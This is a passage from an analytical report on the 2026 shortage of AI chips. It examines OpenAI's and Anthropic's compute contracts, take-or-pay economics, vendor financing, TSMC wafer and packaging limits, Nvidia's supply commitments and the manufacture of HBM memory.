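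OpenAI has continued to receive Nvidia chips, most visibly at Abilene in November. But Oracle runs that site, and the new chips there are B300s rather than Rubins, so the delivery is poor evidence that the letter of intent became a contract.

The agreement with AMD, signed two weeks after the letter, was much firmer. OpenAI made a binding commitment to buy the first gigawatt, either directly or through other companies. AMD gave OpenAI a warrant to buy 160 million of its shares at one cent each. According to The Decoder, AMD then had about 1.62 billion shares, so the warrant covered roughly a tenth of the company.

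OpenAI gains the right to the shares in stages, as the warrant vests. The first batch vests after AMD delivers the first gigawatt, and the last only when purchases reach 6 gigawatts. AMD's share price must also reach a series of targets that rises to $600, and OpenAI must meet technical and commercial conditions before it can use the shares. Any part of the warrant still unvested on 5 October 2030 lapses. AMD redacted the detailed schedule.

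AMD began shipping the MI455X, part of the MI450 series, in volume in the third quarter of 2026, and OpenAI was among the first customers to get Helios racks running. OpenAI has almost certainly not received a full gigawatt yet. AMD's data-centre revenue that quarter was $8.5 billion, and AMD expects its AI products to overtake its server CPUs only in the fourth quarter, according to Eastmoney's *AI算力爆发！AMD财报会* (2026). Accelerator sales to all customers were therefore less than $4.3 billion. A gigawatt of Nvidia racks costs about $32 billion at Bernstein's price. Even if AMD charges half as much, a gigawatt would cost about $16 billion, so the first batch of shares is still some way off. AMD and its customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts in 2027.

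### Anthropic's agreements for Google's chips

Google owns the TPU design, Broadcom turns it into a chip that a factory can produce, and TSMC makes it, according to Tom's Hardware. Broadcom has a separate long-term agreement with Google to develop and supply the chips, according to CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*. Anthropic's contracts therefore depend on Broadcom's own supply of wafers and memory.

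In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement with Google and Broadcom for "multiple gigawatts" of TPU capacity, starting in 2027. Tom's Hardware puts the amount at 3.5 gigawatts.

Anthropic's prospectus shows that it must spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033 under a hosting agreement signed in March, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). The minimum was about $114.5 billion in the version filed a week earlier, and the companies kept amending the contract through October. Anthropic can leave only if Google seriously breaches the agreement and does not fix the breach, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026).

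Anthropic expects to pay a further $125 billion to $150 billion for TPU capacity delivered between 2028 and 2031. The sum depends on pricing, how much capacity arrives and whether certain deployment conditions are met. Anthropic leaves it out of its table of obligations. Anthropic also has $161.2 billion of equipment leases with Broadcom, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

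### Take-or-pay with numbers

A take-or-pay clause makes the buyer pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes delivery. Anthropic's agreements with Google and Amazon achieve much the same through a "true-up", in which Anthropic pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum. At a constant price the rule is

*payment = price × the larger of (quantity taken, minimum quantity)*

Suppose a buyer reserves 100,000 Rubin GPUs for one year at Bernstein's price of $55,000 each, with a minimum of 80,000. If it needs more than 100,000, it has to buy the extra GPUs at the going price. This example assumes that price is 17 percent higher, the increase that server makers expect from Nvidia.

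| GPUs the buyer turns out to need | What it pays | Cost per GPU needed |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | $4.4 billion | $73,300 |
| 100,000 | $5.5 billion | $55,000 |
| 130,000 | $7.4 billion | $57,200 |

If the buyer's demand falls to 60,000 GPUs, it owes $1.1 billion for 20,000 that it does not need. It is usually better off taking them anyway, because it has to pay either way and can resell the chips or rent them out. Reselling them at half price would recover $550 million, but demand for AI tends to fall for many buyers at once, so the resale price may be lower. Some take-or-pay contracts let the buyer collect later what it paid for but did not take. That right is worth less for chips than for natural gas, because a better chip will be on sale by then.

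If demand rises to 130,000 GPUs, the higher price adds about $280 million to the bill, but the delay is likely to do more harm. The vendor owes the buyer only 100,000 GPUs, so the other 30,000 go to the back of the queue and may arrive a year late. An option to buy extra GPUs at the contract price would solve both problems, but a vendor has little reason to offer one cheaply during a shortage.

The same figures give a rough rule for how much to commit. An unneeded GPU costs the buyer $27,500 after resale at half price. A missing GPU costs $9,350 if the higher price is the only penalty. On average, committing to one more GPU then pays off only if the chance of needing it is above

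*27,500 ÷ (27,500 + 9,350) = 75 percent.*

If the wait also costs the buyer $18,150 in lost business per GPU, the threshold falls to 50 percent. A developer that expects to lose much more than that will rationally commit to chips it probably won't need, which helps explain the size of the recent deals.

Anthropic owes $69.8 billion in the twelve months after 30 September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17.0 billion a quarter. But about 80 percent of its revenue in the first half came from businesses that pay according to use, and many customers can cut back or leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic has started to offer discounts to customers who accept fixed minimums, but in June its contracted future revenue was only about $10.8 billion. The $131.9 billion in cash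 and short-term investments it held before the share sale is better protection, enough to cover nearly two years of payments at $69.8 billion a year.

So far Anthropic's demand has risen. Between May and October 2026 it agreed to rent up to $120.5 billion of additional capacity from SpaceXAI. After an initial period, either side can cancel the agreements on 90 days' notice, so Anthropic can leave if its demand falls, but SpaceXAI can also take the capacity back.

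A buyer also needs protection against late delivery. Anthropic can cancel any part of its $44.9 billion agreement with Microsoft that covers capacity Microsoft has failed to deliver. This right matters because Microsoft told investors in October that some of the GPU capacity it rents from others was running late, as Sean notes. A smaller buyer would benefit from insisting on the same clause, because without it the buyer could be paying for GPUs in a building that has no power.

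### Vendors that invest in their customers

A minimum purchase commitment is only as reliable as the buyer's ability to pay, and vendors often supply some of the money. Critics call these deals circular because the vendor invests in a customer, the customer spends the money on the vendor's chips, and the vendor reports the sale as evidence of demand.

Anthropic's filing allows a check on the extent of this. The table compares the shares that Google and Amazon agreed to buy in spring 2026, and the further financing they offered, with the minimum Anthropic must spend with each company. The figures come from Zinner and Sean.

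| | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | $10 billion | $5 billion |
| Further financing, with conditions | up to $20 billion | up to $15 billion |
| Anthropic's minimum spending | $121.3 billion | $110.0 billion |
| Supplier's money as a share of that minimum | 8 to 25 percent | 5 to 18 percent |

Even if every dollar invested went back to the investors, Anthropic would have to find at least three-quarters of the money elsewhere. The table leaves out earlier investments by both companies, which would raise the shares somewhat. But Anthropic's customers paid it $17.0 billion in the third quarter, more than the $9.9 billion cost of its computing and infrastructure. Most of the demand for these chips therefore seems to be real.

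The objection is stronger in a downturn. Google can defer part of its financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, so the money may not arrive just when the minimum payments become hard to meet. Amazon releases further financing in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity, which rewards Anthropic for expanding. If Anthropic ran into trouble, Google and Amazon would each face losses on both a customer and an investment.

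Broadcom's $42 billion is a loan that Anthropic can use only for rent. Anthropic gives Broadcom notes instead of cash, and the interest, normally 9 percent a year, is added to the debt every quarter. If Anthropic paid $1 billion of rent this way, it would owe about $1.56 billion after five years. If Anthropic breached the agreement, new notes would carry 13 percent interest, and the same $1 billion would grow to about $1.9 billion. Broadcom can report a customer for its chips today, but it must wait for the money and bear the risk that Anthropic never pays.

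Nvidia's proposed investment in OpenAI was larger relative to the purchase. Spread evenly over 10 gigawatts, the $100 billion comes to $10 billion per gigawatt, or about 31 percent of the racks' cost at Bernstein's price. The investment would in effect give OpenAI a discount of almost a third on the racks, except that Nvidia would receive shares in exchange.

AMD's warrant works in the opposite direction, because the vendor gives its own shares to the customer, OpenAI. The two companies agreed to treat the warrant as a sales discount for tax purposes, and AMD describes it as a "material inducement" to sign. If every share vested at a price of $600, the warrant would be worth $96 billion, or $16 billion for each gigawatt bought. AMD's other shareholders would bear that cost, because each would own a smaller part of the company. No shares vest until AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, so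 OpenAI can't use them to pay for it, but it could sell the shares that vest then to help pay for the second. According to Eastmoney, warrants held by customers have already caused a large non-cash adjustment to AMD's reported profit.

Outsiders cannot yet add up all the circular money. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with the SEC filings of its suppliers, investors and hosts and found eighteen business ties. Both parties name the relationship in only four of them. Amazon's and Anthropic's valuations of the same notes differ by $15.7 billion.

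### Whether the agreements crowd out other buyers

The argument against these agreements is that they reduce the supply left for other buyers. Suppose a vendor makes 100,000 GPUs a quarter and has promised 60,000 of them, leaving 40,000. If a large customer then signs for another 30,000, buyers without agreements have to share the remaining 10,000 until production grows.

Defenders reply that such contracts increase production. A memory maker or packaging firm will not build a plant based on a forecast, but it may if its customer has firm orders. If the new contract leads suppliers to add capacity for 30,000 GPUs, the other buyers can get as many as they could before the contract. If suppliers add capacity for 50,000, the other buyers can get 20,000 more.

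Some evidence supports the reply. According to Eastmoney, AMD said in November that its customers had expanded their plans over the previous three months and that it had secured more supply to match. AMD now expects revenue to grow by more than 80 percent in 2027. Nvidia raised its own commitments to suppliers by nearly $250 billion in one quarter, a risk it is unlikely to have taken without promises from its customers.

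Long commitments also attract lenders. Investors put up $34.5 billion of debt for more than a gigawatt of TPUs after Anthropic agreed to lease them for five years, according to Epoch AI. Broadcom's support covers $30 billion of this, but the lenders accepted direct exposure to Anthropic for the other $4.5 billion. The loan buys finished racks, so it adds to orders for memory and packaging without funding new plants for either. It helps other buyers only if suppliers respond by expanding.

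The crowding-out argument is stronger for anyone who wants chips in 2027. Nvidia's expected shortfall of $103 billion already accounts for all the commitments its customers and suppliers have made so far, and AMD also says that demand exceeds supply. New plants may well ease the shortage later in the decade, provided the large customers keep to their contracts long enough to pay for them.

Amazon will not keep all of its two million new GPUs for its own use, so other buyers can still rent some of the chips they could not buy. However, a cloud provider may later need the chips it rents out. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warns investors that its cloud suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs". Anthropic is arranging to lease its own data-centre capacity to reduce its dependence on them. Customers without a contract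 like Anthropic's $110 billion agreement with Amazon are more exposed to this risk.

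## Wafers and packaging, and why other vendors' chips meet the same limits

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon all depend on TSMC to make their accelerators, and in 2026 their newest chips all use the same generation of its manufacturing process, N3 (3 nm). *The Great AI Silicon Shortage* (Chiam, Xie and Wang, 2026) calls TSMC the "kingmaker" among the customers competing for N3 wafers. A vendor that has promised 100,000 accelerators can deliver them only if TSMC has allotted it enough wafers.

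Nvidia's Vera CPU and the switch chips in its racks use N3 too, as do many phone processors from Apple, Qualcomm and MediaTek. Chiam and colleagues estimate that AI takes just under 60 percent of N3 output in 2026 and will take 86 percent in 2027.

### How each stage limits output

The industry measures capacity in wafers per month. For logic, this means the silicon wafers on which TSMC makes the dies. For CoWoS packaging, it means wafer-sized sheets of interposer, each of which holds several packages. To turn either figure into accelerators, a planner needs to know how many usable pieces come from each wafer:

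*accelerators per month = wafers per month × good pieces per wafer ÷ pieces per accelerator*

The bigger a chip or package is, the fewer fit on a wafer. Suppose a CoWoS wafer yields 15 good packages and TSMC can process 100,000 wafers a month, enough for 1.5 million accelerators. If the next generation needs a package twice as large, the same lines can package only about 750,000 a month. TSMC could double its packaging capacity and ship no more accelerators than before, although each would be more powerful.

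Chiam and colleagues calculate that a quarter of this year's smartphone wafers on N3, or about 109,000, could instead make some 0.7 million Rubin GPUs. At that rate of about 6.4 GPUs per wafer, a cluster of 100,000 Rubins needs roughly 16,000 wafers. The figure per wafer looks low for wafers that hold dozens of dies, possibly because the estimate allows for the CPUs and switches that go with each GPU.

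Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* uses a middle price of $20,000 for a 3 nm wafer. At that price, the wafers for 100,000 Rubins cost about $310 million, while the finished GPUs sell for $5.5 billion. Nvidia could easily absorb a doubling of the wafer price, and so could its competitors. A higher price would therefore do little to determine who gets the wafers, and TSMC has to choose among customers who can all afford to pay.

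The finished package sits on a substrate, a small layered board that connects the package's very fine wiring to the coarser wiring of the circuit board. Accelerators need large substrates with many layers, built up with an insulating film called ABF, and larger packages need larger substrates. Few companies make these substrates to the required standard. A substrate costs far less than the memory and logic above it, but a shortage of substrates also stops production.

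### How long expansion takes

TSMC has run out of cleanroom, the dust-free factory space in which its machines operate, so it has to build more before it can install more machines. In March 2026 Chiam and colleagues expected TSMC to fall short of demand for the next two years. They think it reacted late, because the AI build-out began at the end of 2022 but TSMC's capital spending did not pass its earlier peak until 2025.

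Until the new space is ready, TSMC is trying to get as much as it can from existing plants by moving some steps of the N3 process to other factories. Chiam and colleagues expected the N3 lines to run above their rated capacity in the second half of 2026.

The quickest way to get more wafers for accelerators is to reallocate them from other customers. If TSMC moved 5 percent of this year's N3 smartphone wafers to accelerators, it could make about 100,000 more Rubins, enough for one large cluster, or about 300,000 of Google's TPU v7. This may happen without anyone forcing it, because expensive memory is raising phone prices. In March, Chiam and colleagues saw signs that phone shipments would fall by more than 10 percent this year. The extra accelerators would still need memory and packaging.

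Expanding substrate capacity takes nearly two years. On 17 November 2026 Nvidia announced an agreement under which Kinsus, a Taiwanese manufacturer, will expand the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia to more than 3.5 times the current level. Kinsus expects to start production in the second half of 2027 and to have all of the new capacity by the third quarter of 2028. Anyone who needs a cluster in 2027 will therefore depend mostly on existing factories.

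### From packaging to power to silicon

Packaging was the first production stage to limit accelerator supply after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Data-centre power then became a serious constraint. By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues considered the industry "firmly in the silicon shortage phase", with both N3 wafers and memory in short supply.

| | CoWoS wafers per month at year-end | TSMC's 3 nm wafers per month, fourth quarter |
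|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000 to 16,000 | no estimate |
| 2024 | 35,000 to 40,000 | about 100,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000 to 75,000 | about 133,000 |
| 2026 | 90,000 to 110,000 | no estimate |

During 2025, CoWoS capacity rose by about 87 percent at the midpoint of the range, while output of 3 nm wafers rose by a third. Output of the 5 nm family, which includes the process used for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, grew by only 27 percent. Packaging was catching up with the supply of logic wafers just as the vendors prepared to move their new chips to 3 nm together.

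These are estimates, because TSMC does not publish its packaging capacity or how many 3 nm wafers it makes. Epoch AI estimates the number of wafers by dividing TSMC's published 3 nm revenue by an assumed price per wafer. For the last quarter of 2025, $8.01 billion divided by $20,000 gives about 400,000 wafers. Epoch considers prices from $17,000 to $22,000 plausible, which gives a range of 364,000 to 471,000. SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Chiam's article, estimated about 385,000.

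Epoch assumes the same price in every quarter. If TSMC's average price actually rose, Epoch has overstated the growth in wafers, and packaging outgrew wafers by even more than its estimates show. The evidence for the packaging figures is weaker, since they come from industry reports of capacity at the end of each year. But even the smallest increase consistent with those reports for 2025, from 40,000 to 65,000, is 63 percent.

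Epoch estimates how much of this capacity each vendor uses by starting from the accelerators sold in a quarter and working back to when their parts went into production. It then adjusts for unsold stock and multiplies by the number of parts in each chip. An error in the assumed timing can put a large batch in the wrong quarter, so annual totals are more reliable than quarterly ones.

Packaging is now easier to find, but the extra capacity does not help buyers much. TSMC plans its CoWoS packaging lines around the logic wafers it expects to make, because a line with no dies to package would stand idle. Other firms can also package chips, and Nvidia turned to one of them, the American company Amkor, for H200 GPUs bound for China.

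Power also remains a problem. In Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held in August, Jensen Huang said that customers often have to secure land, power and a building two or three years ahead. When Joe Moore, an analyst at Morgan Stanley, asked about the key constraint on Nvidia's growth, Huang did not single out any component. Kress had highlighted memory earlier in the call, but mainly for its price. She expected supply to remain a bottleneck until at least the end of Nvidia's fiscal 2028, in January 2028.

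### What Nvidia has reserved

Nvidia deals with these limits by promising to buy parts years in advance. In its filing for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia (2026) lists $279 billion of supply commitments, up from $119 billion three months earlier. In October 2025 the figure was $50.3 billion, according to the company commentary that Boardroom Alpha reproduces. Most of the July total is for memory and manufacturing facilities.

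That is a rise of $160 billion in a quarter. Tom's Hardware's figure of nearly $250 billion, widely quoted as the increase in commitments to suppliers, is therefore too high. The $530 billion total that accompanied it is also misleading, since it includes promises that have little to do with obtaining parts:

| Nvidia's commitments in the July filing | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Supply and manufacturing capacity | 279 |
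| Cloud services, data-centre leases, equity investments and equipment | 87 |
| Cloud capacity and leases intended for customers | 56 |
| Guarantees of customers' leases and power payments | 108.5 |
| **Total** | **530.5** |

Only a little over half of the total is for supply. Nearly all of the guarantees date from August 2026, when Nvidia agreed to back OpenAI's leases at a site in Ohio.

The latest figure is harder to check. *NVIDIA verdoppelt Umsatz und Gewinn* (Schilling) reports that supply commitments reached $390 billion in the October quarter. *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (Shilov, 2026) gives the same figure and puts total commitments to suppliers and customers at $540 billion.

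The $390 billion probably updates the combined total of the first two rows of the table, which was $366 billion in July. In that case, supply commitments are probably a little over $300 billion. If the $390 billion were all for supply, only $150 billion would be left for everything else, down from $251.5 billion in July. A drop of $100 billion in three months is unlikely, because the guarantee for the Ohio site alone can reach $105 billion and the leases last 20 years. Nvidia's overdue October filing should settle the question.

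Nvidia has kept reserving capacity since then. In October it made deals with six suppliers of substrates, packaging, chip testing and optical parts, according to Uko (2026) in *Nvidia is bankrolling AI accelerator supply chain buildout to reserve production capacity*. The deals cover supply from 2027 through 2028. The November announcement added two substrate makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, and more packaging at Amkor and at SPIL in Taiwan. Nvidia seems to expect more wafers by 2028 and wants to be sure it can package them.

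Nvidia must pay $92 billion of the $279 billion by January 2027, $87 billion in the following year and $88 billion in the year after that. If its sales reach $719 billion next year, as its outlook implies, and its gross margin is between 72 and 73 percent, its products will cost it about $198 billion. In July it had therefore reserved about 44 percent of next year's needs, plus whatever it buys this winter and uses later.

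### Whether the reservations starve Nvidia's rivals

Tom's Hardware has described Nvidia's commitments as an attempt "to corner the AI market". The worry is what competition lawyers call foreclosure, in which a dominant company ties up a scarce input so that its rivals cannot get enough of it. Even an excellent AMD accelerator could fail to reach customers if Nvidia had already reserved the parts.

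This worry is fairly well founded until early 2028. TSMC has little room to add N3 capacity before then, and Chiam and colleagues conclude that a company can get more wafers only if another gives some up. Nvidia also brought in $74.4 billion in cash from its operations in the first half of fiscal 2027, so it can pay suppliers to reserve a production line when a smaller chip designer cannot.

Nvidia is paying for new factories. Kinsus will more than triple the substrate capacity it dedicates to Nvidia, without reducing what other buyers have today. AMD, for example, benefits only if Nvidia moves its orders to the new lines and frees space on lines that AMD can use.

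Nvidia does not appear to be hoarding, that is, reserving more parts than it can use in order to keep them from rivals, because it is turning away around $100 billion of business for lack of parts. Its inventory grew from $21.4 billion in January to $31.6 billion in July, but the July figure is only about four months of sales at cost, and Kress attributed the increase to preparations for the Vera Rubin launch.

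Nvidia's rivals are also getting wafers. Google had TPU v7 in production on N3 in 2025, before Nvidia or Amazon used the process, and Chiam and colleagues expected a huge increase in TPU shipments in 2026. AMD says it has secured more supply for next year. TSMC has a reason to keep them all as customers, because a single dominant buyer could dictate the prices TSMC charges.

Phone makers have lost the most so far. If Chiam and colleagues are right that AI will take 86 percent of N3 wafers next year, only 14 percent will be left for phones and ordinary computers, though some are moving to TSMC's newer N2 process anyway. A start-up with its own chip design is in a similar position because it lacks Nvidia's cash and Google's volume. The capacity Nvidia has reserved leaves less for others during the shortage, but it doesn't show that Nvidia is trying to keep AMD or Google out of the market. That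 claim would be more convincing if Nvidia left its dedicated lines idle in 2028 while its rivals were still short of parts.

### What happens to Nvidia if demand falls

A company that reserves parts for several years bets heavily on its customers. Nvidia can cancel, delay or change some of its supply agreements before it places firm orders, but may have to pay to do so.

On the July figures, Nvidia seems unlikely to have promised to buy more supplies than it can use next year. Its commitments for that year total $87 billion, enough for roughly $316 billion of sales. It would have surplus supplies only if sales fell below that level, which is less than half of the outlook and about a quarter below this year's sales. Parts left over from this winter would raise that threshold somewhat.

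If the whole increase since July to the reported $390 billion is for supply and falls in the coming year, Nvidia is committed to buying about $198 billion of supplies. That equals the entire expected cost of its products next year, so any shortfall in sales would leave it with surplus parts. This is an extreme reading of an uncertain number, but it shows why investors are waiting for the filing.

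Kress expects AI developers that rely on Nvidia's financial support to account for about a quarter of Nvidia's business next year. If they all stopped buying, Nvidia's sales would fall to about $539 billion, and it would need $148 billion of supplies. On the July commitments, it would have no surplus. On the extreme reading, it would have about $50 billion of unneeded parts, less than the $65.3 billion it earned in the October quarter. Nvidia could survive that loss, but its suppliers would receive far fewer new orders.

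If one of these customers failed, Nvidia might have to honour a guarantee just as it lost the orders for which it had bought parts. Gerut (2026), in *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast*, presents the August forecast as Nvidia's answer to critics of such "circular financing". Huang and Kress reply that the chips would keep their value because other customers could use them. Their argument is convincing if one developer fails in a growing market, but much less so if demand for AI computing falls everywhere.

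Nvidia has already had to hold a large stock of chips with no immediate buyer. Epoch cites a Reuters report that Nvidia had roughly 700,000 H200 GPUs at the end of 2025, probably meant for Chinese customers once the US government approved the exports.

### AMD, Google and Amazon as other sources

The obvious alternatives to Nvidia depend on most of the same factories, as Chiam and colleagues' survey of chip designs shows, so a buyer who switches vendors to avoid a wait can face the same limits.

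| Accelerator | Logic | Packaging | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | TSMC N3 | CoWoS | Buyers and renters, subject to Nvidia's allocation |
| AMD MI400 family | TSMC N2 and N3 | CoWoS | Buyers and renters, subject to AMD's allocation |
| Google TPU v7 and v8 | TSMC N3 | CoWoS, with some use of Intel's EMIB | Mostly Google and its cloud customers, with whole racks for Anthropic |
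| Amazon Trainium3 | TSMC N3 | CoWoS, with some use of Intel's EMIB | Amazon and its cloud customers |

All of them also need HBM from the same three makers, and the newer designs need more of it. AMD's MI400 has 50 percent more memory than the MI350. Trainium3 and a version of TPU v8 use stacks of twelve memory chips where their predecessors used eight.

AMD comes closest to a direct replacement, because it sells GPUs that a customer can install in its own data centre. Its newest chips also need a little less N3 capacity, because AMD uses N2 for the main computing dies and N3 only for the supporting dies. But N2 is also a TSMC process, and phone makers are moving to it too.

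AMD's volume is still small next to Nvidia's. AMD and its customers plan to deploy about 3 gigawatts in 2027. Kress puts Nvidia's revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin. If data centres keep their present share of Nvidia's sales, its outlook for next year implies around 17 gigawatts. If AMD delivers most of the first gigawatts for OpenAI and Meta in 2027, little more than 1 gigawatt will be left for other buyers. A cluster that draws as much power as 100,000 Rubins would take more than a third of that.

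Google makes TPUs in large numbers, but few organisations can install them in their own buildings. Most customers rent them from Google's cloud, and Anthropic has already reserved several gigawatts of capacity from 2027 onwards. A customer who wants TPUs equivalent to 100,000 accelerators will be negotiating for capacity that Google also needs for its own services. The same is true of Amazon's Trainium3. TSMC started producing wafers for Trainium3 in early 2026, and Chiam and colleagues expected output to increase greatly in the second half of the year.

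Google and Amazon gain a little more independence by using Intel's EMIB, which joins dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate. It does not need a full interposer, so it avoids the CoWoS lines. But packaging is no longer the tightest limit, and the dies still come from TSMC.

Samsung and Intel could in principle make the logic as well. Tesla is having its AI5 and AI6 chips made at both Samsung and TSMC, and Samsung has begun to supply some chips for Nvidia's data-centre products. Intel has the support of the US government. But moving an accelerator to another manufacturer means redesigning much of it, so switching will not produce many chips for 2027.

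More AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are designing their own chips. On the August call Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, asked Huang why Nvidia invests in companies that want to replace its products. Huang answered that many of these chips only run finished models and work for only one cloud or service, while Nvidia's can handle every stage of AI work anywhere. He has an obvious interest in saying so, and Google trains its leading models on its own TPUs. But he is right that a custom chip rarely helps outsiders, because its designer usually keeps it. An OpenAI chip made on an advanced TSMC process would also add to demand for the same capacity.

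A second vendor can still be useful. AMD, Google and Amazon each have their own allocation from TSMC and the memory makers, and one of them may have spare supply when Nvidia does not. However, the buyer's software has to run well on more than one kind of chip, and adapting it can take months of engineering. A buyer should also ask whether the vendor has already reserved the wafers and memory for the order. If it has not, the order will have to wait for TSMC capacity behind earlier reservations, so switching from Nvidia will not avoid the wait.

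### Huawei's separate supply chain

Huawei is the only large vendor that does not depend on TSMC for new chips. US export controls prevent TSMC from making them, so Huawei's Ascend accelerators come mainly from SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer. Orders for Ascend chips therefore do not compete with orders from Nvidia, AMD or Google for TSMC's N3 wafers or CoWoS packaging.

Huawei also faces shortages. Export controls prevent SMIC from buying the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers, so it uses an older process with larger, less efficient circuits. Huawei compensates by connecting more chips, which requires more power and networking. The controls also restrict sales of HBM to China, so Huawei relies on stockpiles and on Chinese memory makers that are still learning to produce it.

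Neither Huawei nor SMIC publishes how many accelerators it makes, but demand in China suggests there are too few. Chinese companies reportedly want $70 billion worth of Nvidia's export-compliant RTX Pro 5500. They would have less reason to want so many if Huawei could supply what they need. A foreign government that ordered 100,000 Ascend chips would be competing with those companies for Huawei's output and would also have to consider how Washington might respond.

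## High-bandwidth memory: how it is made, why it is short and how it is sold

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon can send some of their packaging to firms other than TSMC, but for HBM they all depend on SK hynix, Samsung and Micron. A cluster of 100,000 Rubin GPUs contains 800,000 HBM stacks, which is less than 1 percent of the industry's HBM demand in 2026, or a few days' worth, based on figures from Chiam and colleagues. But the three makers have already promised most of next year's HBM to other customers.

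### Why accelerators need HBM

A language model writes one token (a word or part of one) at a time. Patel and colleagues explain that for every token, the GPU has to read the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, from HBM. It also reads a cache of the conversation so far and adds a little to it. The arithmetic on each number is quick, so the GPU often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating.

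A Blackwell GPU with 192 GB of HBM can read 8 terabytes a second from that memory. If a model's weights fill 160 GB, reading them once takes 20 milliseconds, so the GPU can generate at most 50 tokens a second for one user, however fast its processor is. With memory a tenth as fast, the limit would be 5. Operators partly get round this by serving many users together, so that one reading of the weights produces a token for each of them. But every user needs a separate cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer. Training by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its scores on practice tasks, runs into the same limit because it involves generating a great deal of text.

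Other kinds of memory are poor substitutes for HBM. SRAM, which sits on the processor, is faster but takes up far too much space, and ordinary DRAM modules are cheap but much too slow. HBM has to sit right beside the processor, and only two of the processor's four edges are free for it. With so little room, makers add capacity by stacking memory chips.

The amount of HBM per GPU keeps rising. Nvidia's A100 had 80 GB and Rubin has 288 GB, and in 2025 Nvidia was planning 1,024 GB for Rubin Ultra. A buyer who skips Rubin to avoid the queue and waits for Rubin Ultra would get more powerful GPUs, but 100,000 of them would need about 102 petabytes of HBM, compared with 28.8 petabytes for the same number of Rubin GPUs.

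### Building a stack

HBM starts on much the same DRAM wafers as ordinary memory. The main addition is vertical metal connections, called through-silicon vias or TSVs, that carry power and data up through the stack. The factory etches narrow holes into the wafer, fills them with metal and grinds away the back of the wafer until the ends of the metal show. It then adds tiny solder bumps to both faces so each die can connect to the ones above and below. The die at the top needs no TSVs and has bumps on only one side. Patel and colleagues say the tools for making TSVs are the main bottleneck in converting an ordinary DRAM line to HBM.

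The base die, at the bottom of the stack, is a logic chip that passes data between the DRAM and the accelerator. Samsung makes its HBM4 base die on its own 4 nm process. Some customers want to put their own circuits on the base die. Patel and colleagues name Nvidia, AMD and OpenAI among the companies interested in such custom HBM. Micron expects to make customised versions of the next generation, HBM4E, after a standard one. A custom stack would probably fit only one company's accelerators, so the maker could not easily resell it if the customer cancelled.

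Next, a bonding machine stacks the dies. The vertical connections are only about 40 micrometres apart, so the machine must be accurate to within a few micrometres. SK hynix assembles the whole stack, melts all the joints at once and fills the gaps with a moulding compound. Samsung and Micron press and heat each layer separately, which takes longer. Patel and colleagues say SK hynix's method also removes heat better, which is important because DRAM tolerates heat poorly.

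The finished stack has to be level with the processor beside it, and the current standard limits its height to 775 micrometres, the thickness of a silicon wafer. Adding layers therefore requires thinner dies, which warp and break more easily.

The memory maker tests its stacks, but it can't sell them in volume until the accelerator vendor has qualified them. To do this, the vendor checks that samples work with its own chip at the required speed, power and temperature. The vendor has good reason to be strict, since HBM faults are the most common cause of GPU failures in data from large cloud companies. Qualification can take many months. SK hynix supplied HBM4E samples in the second quarter of 2026, and its customers were still evaluating them in late October.

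A GPU vendor can increase the supply of usable HBM by lowering its performance requirements. In March, Chiam and colleagues reported that Nvidia wanted HBM4 to run at about 11 gigabits per second on each connection, a speed that the makers struggled to reach with acceptable yields. Chiam and colleagues also thought Micron was behind its two rivals, although Micron began shipping HBM4 for Vera Rubin that month, according to S&P Global (2026). Nvidia has since quietly lowered the bandwidth it requires, according to press reports cited in *需求是供应的两倍！SK海力士电话会* (Dong 董, 2026). If so, stacks that were too slow for the old requirement can now go into GPUs.

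### How losses build up with each layer

One bad joint can ruin a stack. If each layer bonds successfully with probability *y*, and there are *n* layers of DRAM on the base die, the share of good stacks is

*stacking yield = yⁿ*

| Yield per layer | 8 layers | 12 layers | 16 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 92% | 89% | 85% |
| 98% | 85% | 78% | 72% |

In a 12-layer stack, lowering the yield of each bond by one percentage point lowers the yield of finished stacks by about ten points. Each failure can also waste a dozen DRAM dies that worked before assembly. Patel and colleagues point out that the formula is slightly optimistic, because small misalignments that are harmless in a short stack can add up in a tall one.

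They believe the makers lose even more at an earlier stage, on the wafer, where delivering enough power through the TSVs is difficult. The makers keep their yields secret. In October SK hynix said only that its HBM4 yield had beaten the plan and that it had raised its target (권 and 박, 2026, *SK하이닉스 "2029년까지 D램·HBM 완판…5년 넘는 계약도 요청"*).

### The wafers behind 100,000 GPUs

The number of DRAM wafers that a cluster needs is

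*wafers = GPUs × stacks per GPU × layers per stack ÷ (dies per wafer × die yield × stacking yield)*

For 100,000 Rubins with eight stacks of 12 layers, the top line comes to 9.6 million dies. Each die holds 3 GB, or 24 gigabits. Patel and colleagues put the density of SK hynix's HBM3, from two generations back, at 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre. At that density a 24-gigabit die covers 150 square millimetres, and about 400 fit on a wafer. If 80 percent of the dies work and each layer bonds with 99 percent success, the calculation is

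*9,600,000 ÷ (400 × 0.80 × 0.886) = about 34,000 wafers.*

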